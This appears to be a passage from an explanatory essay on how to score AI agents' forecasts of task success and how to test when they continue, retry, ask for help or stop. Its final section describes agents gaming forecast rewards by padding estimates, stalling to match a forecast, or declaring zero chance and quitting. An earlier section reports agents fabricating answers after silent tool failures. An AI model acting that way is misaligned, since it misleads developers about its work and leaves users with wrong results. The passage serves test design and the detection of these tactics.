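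Their simplest test hides a prize in one of three boxes. The agent can commit to a box or first open one to check it, which multiplies the prize's value by g. The best policy is to commit once the most likely box has a chance above g of holding the prize. Suppose the chances are 70%, 20% and 10%. If each check leaves 80% of the value (g = 0.8), the agent gets an average of 0.70 of the original prize by committing immediately and 0.75 by checking first. If each check leaves only 60%, checking first yields 0.54, so the agent should commit immediately.

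Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best policy in 23% of games without the probabilities and in 94% with them. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, since nobody could play optimally without knowing the probabilities. But it shows that a small model can do the reasoning once it has them. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning first, it followed the best policy in only 20% of games, even with the probabilities.

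The gains on more realistic tasks were small. In one task, the model could answer a factual question from memory or look it up for a penalty. Ding and colleagues asked the model for its confidence and corrected that figure using its past accuracy, which cut the average calibration error from 62 percentage points to 3. Giving the model the corrected estimate raised its average reward from 0.283 to 0.293.

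In the other task, the model had to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test the format first or run its code straight away. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that always tested first, whatever the penalties. In another training setup, a small program estimated the likely format from the file's name and gave the model its estimates. The resulting model sometimes ran its code first when the penalty for doing so was low, and the average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

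At minute 60, the shop's harness could similarly tell the agent that 20% of past runs that got this far produced a working fix in the next hour, and to weigh one question the same as 40 minutes of running. Ding and colleagues' tasks took only a few steps, so nobody knows how much this would help in a run lasting hours.

### Scoring a forecast made during a run

The agent also needs to learn from its own forecasts. This requires a *proper* scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting what it believes.

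Plausible scoring methods can fail this test. The one that Lin and colleagues used for ranges gives a higher score to a narrower range, provided that it contains the amount actually remaining. Suppose an agent thinks that anything from 30 to 90 more minutes is equally likely. It can expect a score of about 0.09 if it reports that range, but 0.30 if it reports 58 to 90 minutes. The method therefore rewards the agent for leaving out shorter times that it considers just as likely.

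*Quantile loss* is a proper score for a single forecast, such as "if I fix this before the limit, there's a 90% chance that I'll do it within 60 minutes". If α is the stated chance (here 0.9), q the forecast and t the actual time, the loss is

α × (t − q) if the run takes longer than forecast, and (1 − α) × (q − t) if it takes less

This agent loses 18 points on a successful run that takes 80 minutes and 2 points on one that takes 40. If it padded its forecast to 100 minutes, it would lose 2 points on the 80-minute run but 6 on the 40-minute run.

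The forecast chance of success needs its own score, because an estimate of time remaining can't account for the possibility that the agent never finds a fix. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast chance and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. If a run fails, an agent that gave itself a 97% chance scores 0.94, and one that said 50% scores 0.25. The forecast should be for success before a stated limit, so that the result is known by then.

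A fuller method asks the agent for its chance of a working fix by each of several later times. Let F(u) be its forecast chance of a fix within u more minutes, and L the time left until the limit. If the fix comes after t minutes, the score is

[the integral of F(u)² from u = 0 to t] + [the integral of (1 − F(u))² from u = t to L]

If no fix comes before the limit L, the score is the integral of F(u)² from 0 to L. F can level off below 100% to allow for runs that would never reach a fix. If a wrong fix ends the run, the run is scored as if no fix came before L.

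*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) explains why scoring should stop at L. The limit hides everything that would have happened later, so the scorer should cut off the forecast at the same point as the run. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) shows that an older version of this score, which cuts off the forecast only for unfinished runs, isn't proper. For finished runs, the older version penalises any forecast probability that the run would still be going after the limit, and the scoring of unfinished runs doesn't offset this. A forecaster can therefore score better by pretending that every run finishes soon after the limit.

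Suppose that at minute 60 of four similar runs, two agents forecast the chance of a working fix within the next 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes. The optimistic agent gives 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and the cautious agent gives 20%, 30%, 35% and 40%. For simplicity, the table adds the squared errors at those four times instead of integrating. Lower totals are better.

| What happened after minute 60 | Times scored | Optimist | Cautious agent |
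|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed after 25 minutes | 4 | 0.21 | 1.91 |
| Fixed after 70 minutes | 4 | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| Not fixed after 120 minutes | 4 | 2.71 | 0.41 |
| Limit reached after 60 minutes, not fixed | 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Total | 14 | 4.94 | 3.37 |

The cautious agent forecast better overall. If the developer had scored only the two runs that finished, the optimistic agent would have beaten it, 1.23 to 2.83, and training an agent on those scores would teach it to be optimistic. The limit also must not depend on how the run looks, as with the shop's log.

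An average score can still hide the mistake that matters most after an overrun. Suppose an agent always estimates a 70% chance of success. Of 100 runs that reach its original time forecast, 80 eventually succeed. Twenty of the 100 are still going at four times the forecast, and only 4 of those 20 succeed. Across both points, 84 of the agent's 120 estimates were followed by success. That is exactly 70%, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated. But its estimate was too low at the first point, where 80% of runs went on to succeed, and far too high at the second, where only 20% did.

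Testers should therefore check calibration separately at one, two and four times the original forecast, and report how many runs reached each point. This would expose an agent that ignores overruns. The check is a proposal; the forecasting studies described earlier instead grouped forecasts by stage of the run or share of the budget. Testers can ask a copy of the agent the questions, as Lin and colleagues did.

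### A test that no single habit can win

A test set should contain tasks that look alike at the start but call for different responses. With one possible mixture of these tasks, each of three habits gets the same low score.

| Kind of task | Share of the test | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Slow but solvable | one sixth | continue |
| Fault that clears on retry | one sixth | retry |
| Missing fact that only a person knows | one third | ask |
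| Impossible | one third | stop and report why |

An agent responds correctly to a third of these tasks if it always persists, always asks at the first sign of trouble, or always gives up at that point. To do better, it has to tell the tasks apart. The equal split is a design choice and doesn't reflect how often each problem occurs in real work.

Parts of this design already exist. *Bench2Robust* has tasks where retrying works, tasks where the agent must switch to another tool, and tasks where nothing works. It fixes each task's type in advance, so a fault that is supposed to last can't happen to clear and let the agent pass. ImpasseBench adds a check of when the agent had enough evidence to stop.

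Testers need to decide how many retries are reasonable, and weighing the time a retry takes against the time it may save works better than setting a fixed number. In the tests in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a temporary fault clears on half of all retries, while a lasting one never does. If the two are equally common at first, the chance that a fault is temporary falls to 11% after three failed retries. Suppose a successful retry spares the shop's developer a question, saving an expected 90 minutes. If each retry takes a minute, the agent should retry up to six times before asking the developer, but only twice if each takes ten.

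Tests should include some faults that give no error message. Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faulty tools. When the system refused permission to read a file, agents honestly reported failure in 78% of runs and made up an answer in 15%. When a tool returned only part of the data without saying so, they gave a false answer in 38%. In one example, an agent received only half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. A test that used only clear error messages would miss most of these false reports.

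Testers must deliberately build the impossible tasks, because repeated failure doesn't prove that a task can't be solved. If an agent fails all ten runs of a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), which examined 125 tasks that no agent had passed without cheating, also warns that unclear instructions or a faulty grader can produce the same result as real difficulty. The safest method is to take a task that agents can solve and block every route to success. For slow tasks, testers need at least one successful run to show that waiting can lead to success.

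Repeated runs also show how consistently an agent decides to ask for help. If it asks in five of ten runs of the same task, its decision depends partly on chance, which a single run can't reveal. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, because an agent that asks half the time will often ask in as few as three or as many as seven of them.

Testers should run trivial agents through a test before using it on real ones. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a program that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a popular test of customer service agents. Some of those tasks required the agent to refuse a request, and the grader checked only that the database hadn't changed. A test of stopping is especially prone to this mistake, so it should credit a stop only if the agent correctly explains what blocked it.

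Partial scores also show how far an agent got before it stopped. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had earned an average of 11% of the available reward when it stopped early, whereas Kimi K2.7 Code had earned 51%. A pass-or-fail score would treat both as the same failure, even though K2.6 stopped with most of the work undone.

### How an agent could cheat

If the developer penalises only overruns, the agent can avoid the penalty by forecasting ten hours for every task. Quantile loss discourages this by also penalising forecasts that are too long, but the agent can then reduce its loss by delaying. For example, if it forecasts 60 minutes and finishes in 20, it can wait another 40 minutes to match its forecast.

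Suppose the reward subtracts w times the quantile loss. Each minute by which the agent beats its forecast then costs it w × (1 − α), while waiting for a minute costs it c in running time. Waiting pays if

w × (1 − α) > c

For a median forecast and a penalty of 1 per minute of running time, w must therefore be less than 2. If the agent isn't penalized for running time, any weight on forecasts gives it a reason to wait. This condition follows from the arithmetic, but nobody seems to have tested it in training.

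Proper scores assume that the forecaster can't affect the result. When the forecaster can, these scores can reward changing the world to match the forecast, as *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for yes-or-no questions where the forecast has only a limited effect on the result, some scores make the highest-scoring report as close to honest as you like. No score can do this for questions with more than two possible answers. That is a reason to train agents on yes-or-no questions such as "Will there be a working fix by minute 90?" instead of asking for an exact time.

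The easiest way for an agent to cheat is to say it has no chance of success and then stop, which makes the forecast come true even if the fault was one edit away from a fix. Testers could catch this by saving the state of the run when the agent gives up and letting several copies continue from there without seeing the forecast. *SecondChance* (2026) already uses saved states from real runs that had gone wrong in a similar way, to study how agents recover from errors. If 7 of 20 copies fixed the fault, the agent's chance was about 35%, and it should lose points for saying zero.
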